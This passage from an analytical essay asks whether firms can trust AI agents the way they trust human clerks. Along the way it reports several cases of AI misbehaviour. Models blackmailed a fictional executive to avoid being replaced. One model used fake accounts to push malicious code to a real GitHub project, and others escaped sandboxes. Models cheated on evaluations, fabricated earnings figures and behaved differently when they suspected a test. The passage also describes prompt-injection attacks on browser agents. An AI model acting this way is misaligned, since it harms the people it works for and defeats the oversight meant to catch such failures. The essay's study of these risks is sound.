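Suppose the invoice agent has improved and, by the firm's measurements, now makes 20 errors a month in 10,000 invoices, as many as the hurried clerk. According to premise 4 of the parity argument, the firm runs the same risk with either one. That is true only if the approver catches the agent's errors as easily as the clerk's, thieves find the agent no easier to exploit, and the agent's errors still come a few at a time.

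### Errors where nobody looks

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, doubt that a person approving an agent's work will catch its mistakes. People's mistakes mostly come at the edge of what they know and tend to cluster. People err more when they are tired or distracted, and those who can't do something, such as calculus, often admit it. Institutions have designed their checks around these patterns: casinos rotate their dealers, hospital staff mark the correct limb before an operation, and bookkeepers enter every sum twice. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make mistakes at seemingly random times, on easy subjects as well as hard ones, and with as much confidence as when they are right. A firm that uses a model to solve a business problem therefore also has to be sure, they write, that the model won't get basic concepts wrong,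 such as "what money is".

The timing of errors affects how many a check can find. Suppose 15 of the clerk's 20 errors fall in the last three days of the month, when the clerk rushes through 2,000 invoices. A colleague who rechecks those 2,000 at a minute each can find 15 errors in about 33 hours. If the agent's 20 errors are spread evenly across the month's invoices, the same 33 hours will find about four. To find 15, the colleague would have to spend 125 hours rechecking 7,500 invoices.

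The type of error matters too. If the approver catches nine out of ten of the clerk's typing mistakes, 2 of the 20 errors get through. Suppose the agent instead pays the right amount to a real supplier unrelated to the invoice. The approver might catch only half of those errors, and 10 would get through. If each wrong payment costs the same, the firm loses five times as much through the agent as through the clerk, although they have the same error rate.

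Driverless cars made strange errors before office agents did. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 article in IEEE Spectrum by Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who had advised NHTSA on safety, draws five lessons from the cars. One is that AI systems fail in ways that are hard to predict. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of a bus, which many experts had thought nearly impossible for a car with cameras, radar and laser sensors. The bus was articulated, and the software had estimated the position of its rear end from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The laser sensor had detected the bus correctly, but the software rejected its data.

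Cummings also describes phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models, whose drivers are supposed to supervise the software. The driver behind such a car is in much the same position as the approver, because people leave enough room for the stops they expect from other people, and a stop without a cause surprises them.

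Waymo's record is good evidence that a machine can make strange errors and still be safer than people. Its cars have done things that no careful driver would do, such as driving past children at a stopped school bus, but they injure people much less often than human drivers do. A crash rate already includes the harm a car does by surprising other drivers, whereas an invoice agent's error rate doesn't show how many errors approvers miss because they didn't expect them. To compare an agent with an employee in the same way, a firm has to count the wrong payments that remain after approval.

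Parts of Schneier and Sanders's January 2025 description are now out of date. Agents' errors cluster on particular tasks rather than occurring at random. GPT-5, for example, always failed some of METR's tasks and always solved others. But a firm may have to run the agent to find out which tasks it fails. Whether their point about confidence holds now depends on the model, because some agents in the Princeton tests were much better than others at telling their successes from their failures.

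Some of the models' odd behavior was also more human than it looked, as Schneier and Sanders concede. Models change their answers when someone rewords a question, and so do people in opinion polls. Some models also share the human tendency to remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. The essay recommends training models to make more human-like mistakes and inventing new checks for the mistakes that remain unlike ours. For example, a firm could ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, which a human employee would find very annoying. Like a majority vote among copies, this helps only with errors that vary from run to run.

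The newest models seem to make subtler mistakes. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 with teams working on biology and rare-earth problems, and its November 2026 report, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited studies with only shallow relevance and overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on earlier work. Many supervisors of graduate students will recognise both mistakes, which are far closer to human error than Schneier and Sanders's example of a model that might propose that cabbages eat goats. They are also harder to notice. In each of the two scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and people who depend on a tool that much are badly placed to check it. This was one exercise in scientific research, so it is weak evidence about how agents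 fail at tasks such as handling invoices.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests that are closer to the work of an accounts department. OpenAI put its models in simulated offices with email, web browsers and sales software, and gave them tasks with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0%, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, at 6.8%. When OpenAI told the models when they had to get the user's approval, for instance before making certain purchases, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. This ordinary office rule removed about four-fifths of the older model's unauthorised transactions, so at least some checks that firms designed for people also work on agents. OpenAI made the tests hard on purpose and did not give them to human staff, so the results don't show how often agents would make these errors in everyday work,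 or whether they would make fewer than clerks.

This evidence suggests that because agents' errors are strange, there is good reason to measure which ones get past the approver, but less reason to expect that the result will always be worse.

### Strangers who write to the agent

An agent that replaces an invoice clerk reads messages from strangers all day, as the clerk did. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text it reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked the agent in the Atlas browser to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent came across an email that the testers had planted and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

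That month the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that nobody may ever be able to prevent this completely. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the centre, explains why by comparing the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats a stranger's text as a command. Programmers learned to prevent that attack by keeping commands and data apart, which works because a database handles the two differently. But a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to give priority to its owner's instructions, or mark which parts are data, but these methods only make an attack less likely to succeed.

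The NCSC advises assuming that an attacker will sometimes succeed and limiting what the attacker gains. David C passes on a rule for this from an online discussion between two programmers: while an agent is processing text from somebody, it should have no more power than that person. A supplier may send the firm an invoice but may not release a payment, so an agent reading the supplier's email should not be able to release one either. Ordinary software or a person would have to release it. David C adds that if a firm cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

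This advice would bar the agent from doing the clerk's whole job, because the clerk both reads suppliers' emails and enters payments. It would change little for the many firms where a different person already releases the money. A small firm that lets one trusted person do everything could not safely replace that person with one agent, even if the agent made fewer mistakes.

OpenAI agrees that prompt injection, like scams that target people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it is more hopeful about reducing the risk. It trained an AI attacker to look for ways of misleading its browser agent, and uses the attacks that succeed to train the agent to resist. It says it wants people to be able to trust the agent "the way you'd trust a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

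Developers' own reports show rapid progress since then. The security firm Gray Swan has a benchmark of attacks on agents. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 in July, down from 5.5% for an earlier model, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In 129 scenarios with Anthropic's own browser software, no attack succeeded. In September, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two companies may have used different sets of attacks, so their percentages can't be used to tell whose model is safer.

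Developers also get better results on their own tests than on other people's. On OpenAI's internal evaluation, the share of attacks that GPT-6 Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it fell by a factor of only three. The two tests count differently, which may explain part of the gap, but OpenAI also used its AI attacker to train the model, so the internal test probably resembles the training.

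Success rates for repeated attempts matter because an attacker can usually try again. In November 2025, strong attacks got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. The model must therefore have been quite secure in some situations and weak in others. An average doesn't show this difference, and a determined attacker would look for the situations where the model is weak.

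In one university's tests, 3% of the staff typed their password into a form after a single fake email. An agent that gives way 2% of the time after 15 attempts by experts may already be harder to fool than the people it replaces, so I don't think the success rate is the main objection any more. The greater difference is that a successful attack on an agent is easier to reuse. A text that works on one firm's agent will probably work on every firm with the same model and a similar set-up, and the attacker may be able to practise in private first. Deceiving a clerk only teaches the attacker how to deceive that clerk, and each new try risks a warning to the whole office.

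The record of driverless cars is of little help here, because few people try to make them fail. Nearly everyone else on the road wants to avoid a crash as much as Waymo does. A prankster can stand in front of a Waymo, but has to go to the car, can hold up only a few cars at a time and makes no money from it. Someone attacking AI agents can write to thousands of them from another country at almost no cost, and makes money from each one that pays. Attackers also adapt. Heavy rain doesn't change once Waymo's software can handle it, but a thief whose method stops working will look for a new one. An agent's losses therefore depend on how many people are attacking it as well as on how good it is, and a year without a loss may mean only that thieves have not noticed it yet.

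### A thousand copies of one clerk

Failures are correlated if they tend to happen together because they share a cause. Two clerks in different towns rarely make the same mistake on the same day, but two agents that run on the same model may well do so, since they have the same weaknesses and may get the same faulty update.

Imagine 1,000 workers, each with a 0.001 chance of making a serious error on a given day. Whether they are people or agents, the expected number of errors is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 a day. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from that average, depends on the correlation. If there are *n* workers, each has a chance *p* of an error, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, then

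standard deviation = √( *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*] )

If the errors are independent, *ρ* is 0, the bracketed term is 1, and the standard deviation is √0.999, or about 1. If *ρ* is 0.1, the bracketed term is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, and the standard deviation is √100.8, or about 10.

A correlation of only 0.1 can describe a very uneven pattern. Suppose that no agent makes a serious error on 99 days out of 100, and that on the remaining day a shared problem, such as a bad update, gives each agent a 10% chance of making one. That day produces an average of 100 errors, so the overall average is still one a day, and the correlation is almost exactly 0.1. The table compares this case with independent errors and with the extreme case where all agents always fail together.

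| Correlation | Average errors a day | Standard deviation | Days without an error | What a bad day looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 37% | 5 or more errors, about once in 270 days |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 99% | about 100 errors, once in 100 days |
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 99.9% | all 1,000 fail, once in 1,000 days |

All three rows have the same failure rate and the same expected loss. But if the firm has a small team that can fix five errors a day, independent errors would exceed its capacity about once in four and a half years. In the second row, the team would face 95 more errors than it could fix every hundredth day. If the errors were wrong payments, much of the money might be gone before anyone could deal with them.

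Correlation can also make a trial misleading. Over 60 days, 1,000 independent workers would make about 60 serious errors, enough for the firm to estimate their failure rate fairly well. The agents in the second row have a 55% chance of making none in the same period. A manager could easily conclude that they are far more reliable than people, even though their long-run failure rate is the same.

Spreading the risk over more agents of the same kind doesn't help either. With 100,000 independent workers, the expected number of errors is 100 a day and the standard deviation is only 10, so the total is quite predictable. Insurers use this effect to make money from risks they can't predict one by one. But with a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 1,000, still ten times the average. Splitting the work between two unrelated models would help. In the bad-days example, it would lower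 the standard deviation for 1,000 agents from 10 to about 7.

The second signature also becomes less useful if agents check one another. If a second agent independently caught nine out of ten of the invoice agent's 20 monthly errors, 2 would get through. But if both agents run on the same model, and 12 of the 20 errors come from invoices that this model always misreads, the checker would miss all 12 and catch most of the rest, so about 13 would get through. GPT-5 always fails the same tasks, which is evidence that this can happen. A checker from another vendor should do better, but the two probably share some weaknesses because vendors train their models on much of the same public text.

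Human errors are partly correlated too. A confusing new tax form or a bad instruction from head office can mislead a whole department. But people learned their jobs in different places, and somebody usually asks about the form before a thousand clerks have filled it in wrongly. The correlation between invoice agents' errors is unknown. It may be close to zero on an ordinary day, because each agent is working on different invoices, but the agents could fail together on the rare day when they all meet the same problem.

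### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars had such a day on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco overloaded their remote staff. Waymo (2026) reported to the California regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Their software treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, which worked without notable trouble for the first few hours. Sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. At about 5 p.m. these requests began to far exceed their usual number, and at 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service.

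The staff could not keep up because all the cars relied on them at the same time. Suppose 20 assistants can each answer 60 requests an hour, or 1,200 in total. If 1,100 requests an hour come in, no car waits long, but if 1,500 come in, 300 cars are still waiting after an hour, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. Each car followed a cautious rule that would have worked well if only a few of them had needed help.

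Firms that make their agents ask for approval have the same weakness. If an update makes every agent unsure about the same invoice format, an approver who usually handles 50 doubtful invoices a day could get 1,000 the next morning. Payments would have to wait, or the approver would start signing without reading.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area affected by the blackout, and in more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops were unrelated to traffic signals being out, and outsiders can't tell how many would have happened on a normal Saturday because Waymo keeps its ordinary figures confidential. In its account of a public hearing on the blackout, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops. It also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars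 by hand.

The accounts differ most on emergencies. At a conference with the regulator, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In its later filing, Waymo mentioned two cars that first responders had to move themselves. San Francisco reported three events that directly affected its fire department, but said its records could not give the full picture. SFCTA gave a more alarming account, in which at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

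As with the school buses, none of this appears in Waymo's crash rate. A single human driver can also block a fire engine, but 829 human drivers would not all have been waiting for the same few people to answer. Human drivers also added to the gridlock, and police had to direct traffic at some intersections. Waymo blames the congestion mainly on the scale of the outage, which is plausible, though the company has an interest in that explanation.

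Stanford CIS, the university's internet and society centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case. Cummings reported a smaller jam in 2023, when about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the operations centre and trapped a driver among them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned after the blackout that in an earthquake or a large fire, hundreds of stopped cars could block the roads when the city most needs them. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco at the time. The danger grows with the size of the fleet, even if each car's failure rate stays the same.

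### One repair for every copy

But a repair can reach every copy at once, whereas an employer can't teach a thousand clerks a lesson overnight and be sure that they all remember it. Within days of the power cut, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) announced a fleet-wide update that gives the cars more information about outages, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. By the end of January, Waymo could also mark an area as blacked out and had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests. Similarly, after its AI attacker found a new class of prompt injection, OpenAI trained a new version of its browser agent and gave it to every Atlas user.

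Cummings's first lesson helps explain why this works. She argued that driverless cars move human error from the driver to the programmer, and that it stays hidden in the code until something triggers it. Every car has the same coding error, but one good correction removes it from all of them.

Repairs can greatly change how agents compare with clerks. Over 1,000 days, the 1,000 clerks with independent errors would make about 1,000 serious ones. The agents that have one bad day in 100 would also make about 1,000, or about 100 on each of ten bad days. If five causes each account for two of those days, and the vendor repairs each cause after its first appearance, the agents make about 500 errors, half as many as the clerks. If every bad day has a different cause, the repairs prevent none of these errors.

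One Waymo update spread the school bus fault across the fleet, and a later update meant to fix it did not end the violations. Similarly, a vendor that quickly fixes one weakness in its invoice agent might introduce a different one for every customer on the same night.

A firm can protect itself by updating its agents in stages. If it gives a new version to only 50 of its 1,000 agents for the first week, a fault that makes 10% of them fail would cause about 5 errors instead of 100, and the other 950 agents could take over the work. But a version that fails only in unusual conditions, as Waymo's procedure did in the power cut, may pass this trial and later fail on all 1,000 agents. The firm therefore also needs a daily limit on the total its agents can pay out, because a limit on each agent does little if a thousand of them reach it at once.

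## Is a good record enough to trust an agent as one trusts a colleague?

Suppose the firm has dealt with the strange errors, the thieves and the days when every agent fails at once, and after two years its invoice agent has a cleaner record than any clerk it ever employed. Some people would still say the firm shouldn't trust the agent as it trusts a colleague, because trust means more than expecting few mistakes. Reducing the error rate further can't answer this objection.

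### Relying on something and trusting someone

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), starts from the fact that people can't guard everything they care about. She can't watch her stamp collection all day or take her rubber tree on her travels, so she has to leave them with people who could sell the stamps or let the tree die. She distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. To trust people, in her sense, is to rely on their good will, which makes betrayal possible. Kant's neighbours could use his regular habits as a clock, but if he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them without betraying them, because they were relying only on his habits.

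A firm relies on its accounting software much as Kant's neighbours are said to have relied on his regular walks to tell the time. If the software adds up a column wrongly, the staff complain to the vendor but don't feel betrayed, as they would if a clerk who had worked there for ten years emptied the account.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can only rely on one, because it has no feelings toward them and nobody can hold it responsible. Ryan also worried that calling a machine trustworthy draws attention away from the people who build and use it. C. Thi Nguyen thinks that trust doesn't require good will. In Nguyen's account, to trust something is to stop questioning it, the way a climber hangs from a rope without thinking about it. By that definition people can trust an agent, but doing so may be unwise. The managers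 who checked the work of an "AI team member" less closely than the work of a tool may already have trusted it too much.

The firm can use Baier's distinction without settling what "trust" means. Suppose two clerks have each paid 100,000 invoices without a serious error. One is honest because she would be ashamed to steal, and the other because he believes the firm records his screen. Their records are identical, but if the recording system breaks, only the first clerk's invoices are safe. Knowing why people behave well helps an employer predict what they will do in a new situation.

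Employers have a lifetime of experience with other people and know roughly how shame, loyalty and fear of prison affect them. They still often misjudge motives, and most employees who commit fraud had passed their background checks. But with an agent, a firm has much less to go on besides the agent's record.

### What 300,000 clean invoices prove

The calculation that gave 275 million miles for road deaths also works for tasks. To be 95% confident that an agent has fewer than one serious failure in 100,000 tasks, the firm needs about 300,000 tasks in a row without a serious failure. At 10,000 invoices a month, that takes two and a half years. If one serious failure happens, the firm needs about 474,000 tasks in total, which takes nearly four years.

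The result holds only if the same agent keeps doing the same kind of work, and neither the agent nor the work is likely to stay the same for long. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between June and November 2026, and at that pace a record of two and a half years would cover more than ten versions. Thirty similar firms could pool their invoices and reach 300,000 in a month, before the vendor changes the model, but this works only if the agents' failures are independent of one another.

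A good record can also lead the firm to change the work. After 300,000 clean invoices, the firm will be tempted to drop the second signature or raise the payment limit. But the agent earned its record with both controls in place, so the record is weaker evidence about what will happen without them. Firms make the same mistake with people, and long-serving employees cause larger fraud losses than new ones.

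A record of results also may not show how the agent got them. Suppose an order number is missing, and the agent finds it by logging in with a password left in an email. If it then pays the right supplier the right amount, the invoice counts as a success. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, looked for this kind of shortcut in cybersecurity tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), it put five leading models through 475 runs each, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or getting around network restrictions. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. UK AISI doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone. Still, a firm that wants to know how its agent behaves should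 check the agent's logins and file access as well as its payments.

### Machines that can tell a test from real work

Waymo's record is strong evidence partly because it comes from carrying passengers on public roads. The company didn't have to assume that its cars would drive as well for customers as they did in tests.

Volkswagen's diesel cars showed that this assumption can fail for a machine. Until 2015 the company sold about 11 million of them worldwide with software that could recognise an official emissions test, partly by detecting that the steering wheel stayed still while the car's wheels turned. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. No number of clean laboratory tests would have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose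 it by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests often contain odd details, such as invented companies or an obstacle that seems deliberately placed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, explains that more capable models are better at spotting such details, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

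Researchers call this evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Suppose an invoice agent were equally suspicious and always behaved well when it suspected a test. If it passed 300,000 tests, only the 12,000 it took for real work would be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. By the same rule of three, those would rule out a rate of serious failure above one in 4,000 tasks, a bound 25 times weaker than the firm had hoped for.

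That is the worst case, since a model may suspect a test and behave no differently, or even behave worse. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test's graders want, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests had some value. Evaluation awareness therefore makes a test score less reliable, but the true figure may be better or worse.

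### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* tested what models would do in a situation that an ordinary record doesn't include. It gave 16 leading models, from several companies, control of the email at a fictional firm. Each model played "Alex", an agent that could read the company's messages and send its own without approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions gave it a harmless goal, to serve American interests. Alex then came across emails showing that the company was changing direction, that an executive called Kyle would replace it that day with a model that had the opposite goal, and that Kyle was having an affair.

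Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle, but the researchers closed off the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%. GPT-4o did so in 15% of its runs, and Llama 4 Maverick in none until a small change to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

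The researchers also varied the causes. Some models misbehaved when they faced only replacement, and some when they faced only a conflict over goals. No model misbehaved when it faced neither. In a second scenario, some models leaked a military contractor's blueprints to a competitor. Direct orders not to do such things often failed to stop them.

In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 ran the mailbox through an ordinary desktop. In some runs, it handled routine emails normally and even deflected a security threat to the company. Anyone judging it by that work would have given it a good reference. The blackmail came after an email of a kind it had not received before. Similarly, an invoice agent could process 300,000 invoices without ever reading that the firm was about to replace it.

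But the experiment is poor evidence of how often this would happen. Anthropic designed the scenario so that blackmail was the model's only way to reach its goal, and it says that models preferred ethical means when they had any. It knew of no such case in real use. No one put people through the same scenario either. Some employees about to lose their jobs would presumably also resort to blackmail if they had a compromising email and no honest option, though surely fewer than 96%.

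The models may also have noticed that the story was artificial. When Anthropic had Claude first decide whether it was in a test, Claude misbehaved less often in the runs where it said it was. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests, describes its own text-only version in *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That*. Claude Opus 4 immediately identified the scenario as a test when the fictional company was called TechCorp, and again after the testers changed all the names. It stopped mentioning a test only after they added unrelated emails, such as IT tickets, and made the incriminating ones subtler.

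Anthropic reported in May 2026 that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. Mint's *Anthropic fixes its 'evil' AI problem, explains why Claude resorted to blackmail* describes how the company achieved this. Anthropic blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. Training the model to give principled advice to users facing ethical dilemmas cut the blackmail rate to 3%. Training it on documents about Claude's principles together with stories about well-behaved AI reduced such misconduct by more than a factor of three.

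Those stories had nothing to do with the blackmail scenario, which is the best reason to think that the models learned something more general than how to pass this test. The other explanation for their good behaviour is that newer models recognise the test. A blog post, *Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's Coding Legacy*, quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company found almost no self-interested deception. Anthropic added that the model sometimes identified a scenario as a test and generally behaved "unusually well" afterwards. Both explanations are probably partly true. Anthropic cautions that its audits cannot yet rule out a highly capable model acting on its own in harmful ways.

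### When a model takes real people for part of a test

Evaluation awareness can also cause harm directly. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls this a serious incident, although it did no real-world harm.

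In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari (2026) reports that the model often continued the attack even when it had information that its target was a real person uninvolved in the test. Its reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated. An employee who takes a real fire alarm for a drill makes a similar mistake, but few employees suspect a drill so often. An invoice agent that receives a strange but genuine payment request may decide that nobody would really send it, and conclude that paying it does no harm.

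Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier, similar cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models' behaviour was more excusable than in UK AISI's tests, because they had believed what people told them. Both Anthropic and UK AISI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking, so the incidents don't show what the models on sale would do.

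Newer versions do much better in tests. In November 2026 Anthropic reported on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from everything else. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox:

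| Model | Scenarios in which it used something from outside |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model had suspected a test in half of the scenarios and never left the sandbox in those, it would have left the sandbox in 6.2% of the rest, still far below 39%. Suspicion could explain the whole drop only if the model had suspected a test in about 92% of the scenarios and behaved perfectly in all of them. This is possible, given how often UK AISI found it suspicious in other tests, but better training is the more likely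 explanation for most of the drop.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

The table also shows how little one version's record can prove about the next. The rate fell by more than 90% within half a year, and a later change could be an equally large rise. Developers still rely on such records. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses experience with earlier models as one argument that a severe hidden fault is unlikely. It acknowledges that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The blogger thezvi tentatively agrees that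 the risk from Mythos 5.2 is low and likes that Anthropic argues from what has changed since the last release, but fears that the company will keep repeating old arguments and dismiss each small change. Together, many small changes could make an old argument false.

### Watching people and testing models

Employees also behave better when someone is watching. Hospital staff clean their hands more often when they can see an observer, and drivers slow down for speed cameras. Firms know this and still trust employees, but they hold surprise audits, which work because clerks can't tell which day's payments the auditor will check.

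Developers can investigate a model's misconduct more thoroughly than an employer can investigate a clerk's. After the GitHub incident, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 many times from the same point in the transcript. It launched the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. An employer cannot repeatedly return a clerk to the same situation, with no memory of the earlier occasions, to learn whether a theft was a one-time lapse or a habit.

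Developers can also search everything a model has done. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. No employer could read that much of its employees' work, and most employees would object. But a search can still miss incidents, as Anthropic's first one did. It covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the group that contained the fourth incident.

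The best way to deal with evaluation awareness is to build the test from real work. OpenAI takes anonymised conversations that people had with an older model and has the new model write the next reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a trial with four models and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, one of the four, the researchers fixed their predictions before they saw any data from real use. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the method correctly predicted the direction of noticeable changes in frequency between versions 92% of the time. The figure for standard tests was 54%, about the same as chance. The researchers say the method would also have caught GPT-5.1 using its web browser as a calculator and then telling people it had searched the web.

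Agents are harder to test in this way because they act as well as talk. OpenAI has a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, and an inconsistent response can reveal that the situation is artificial. To find bad behaviour too rare to appear in ordinary use, OpenAI has other AI agents repeatedly change the tasks. These agents have found models that used other people's passwords and models that invented replacement records without telling the user.

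Some of these advantages may not last. Testers learn a lot from the reasoning that models write out before they act, but some models wrote very little before the steps that UK AISI flagged as cheating. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

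An ordinary firm can't search a vendor's transcripts, but it can copy the surprise audit. Each month it could slip 100 forged invoices, identical in appearance to real ones, among the 10,000 that arrive. If the agent pays none of them in three months, the firm can be 95% confident that it would pay fewer than 1% of forgeries of that kind. The agent may know that tests happen, but like the clerk it can't tell which invoices are tests, as long as the firm gives it no other clue, such as a special folder for the test payments. This measures how the agent behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test, though it doesn't reveal the agent's motives.

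### Who answers for a failure

Dismissing a thief and going to the police discourages other employees, keeps the thief away from the firm's money and warns the next employer. It also gives the people who lost something a person to blame, which matters if, as Baier thought, trust is something that can be betrayed.

Agents break this system. In September 2026 OpenAI published reports on six incidents with models it was testing. In one, a model answering routine questions about earnings in a California county found an exposed key, in effect a password for another service, and used it without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* says a person who did this in any other profession probably wouldn't have much of a career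 for long.

As far as anyone knows, punishing a model would achieve nothing, but there are other ways to do some of what punishment does for people. A developer can withdraw a model from every customer at once, whereas no court can keep a dishonest clerk who moves to another town out of every job. The developer can also retrain the model, and Anthropic's work on blackmail suggests that retraining can change behaviour more thoroughly than a manager's warning. Deterrence is the only function of punishment that has no direct equivalent.

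Even if an agent does not fear consequences, the people behind it can. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States over cars built to cheat on emissions tests, and courts there sent an engineer and a manager to prison. A vendor whose agent steals also loses customers, and because every copy is the same, one scandal can hurt all of its sales. So a firm can rely on its agent and reserve its trust, in Baier's sense, for the people who made the agent, since they can betray the firm. But that trust is better justified if somebody can punish them for doing so.

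### Who pays

Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees do to others in the course of their work, and so far the law has treated AI systems in much the same way. In the best-known decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, for its chatbot's wrong advice on refunds. The tribunal member reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it.

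The Air Canada decision is narrower than people often suggest. The customer won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and it had offered no information about what kind of chatbot it was. A company that could show careful testing might have had a defence. The sum was small, the customer had no lawyer, and other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision.

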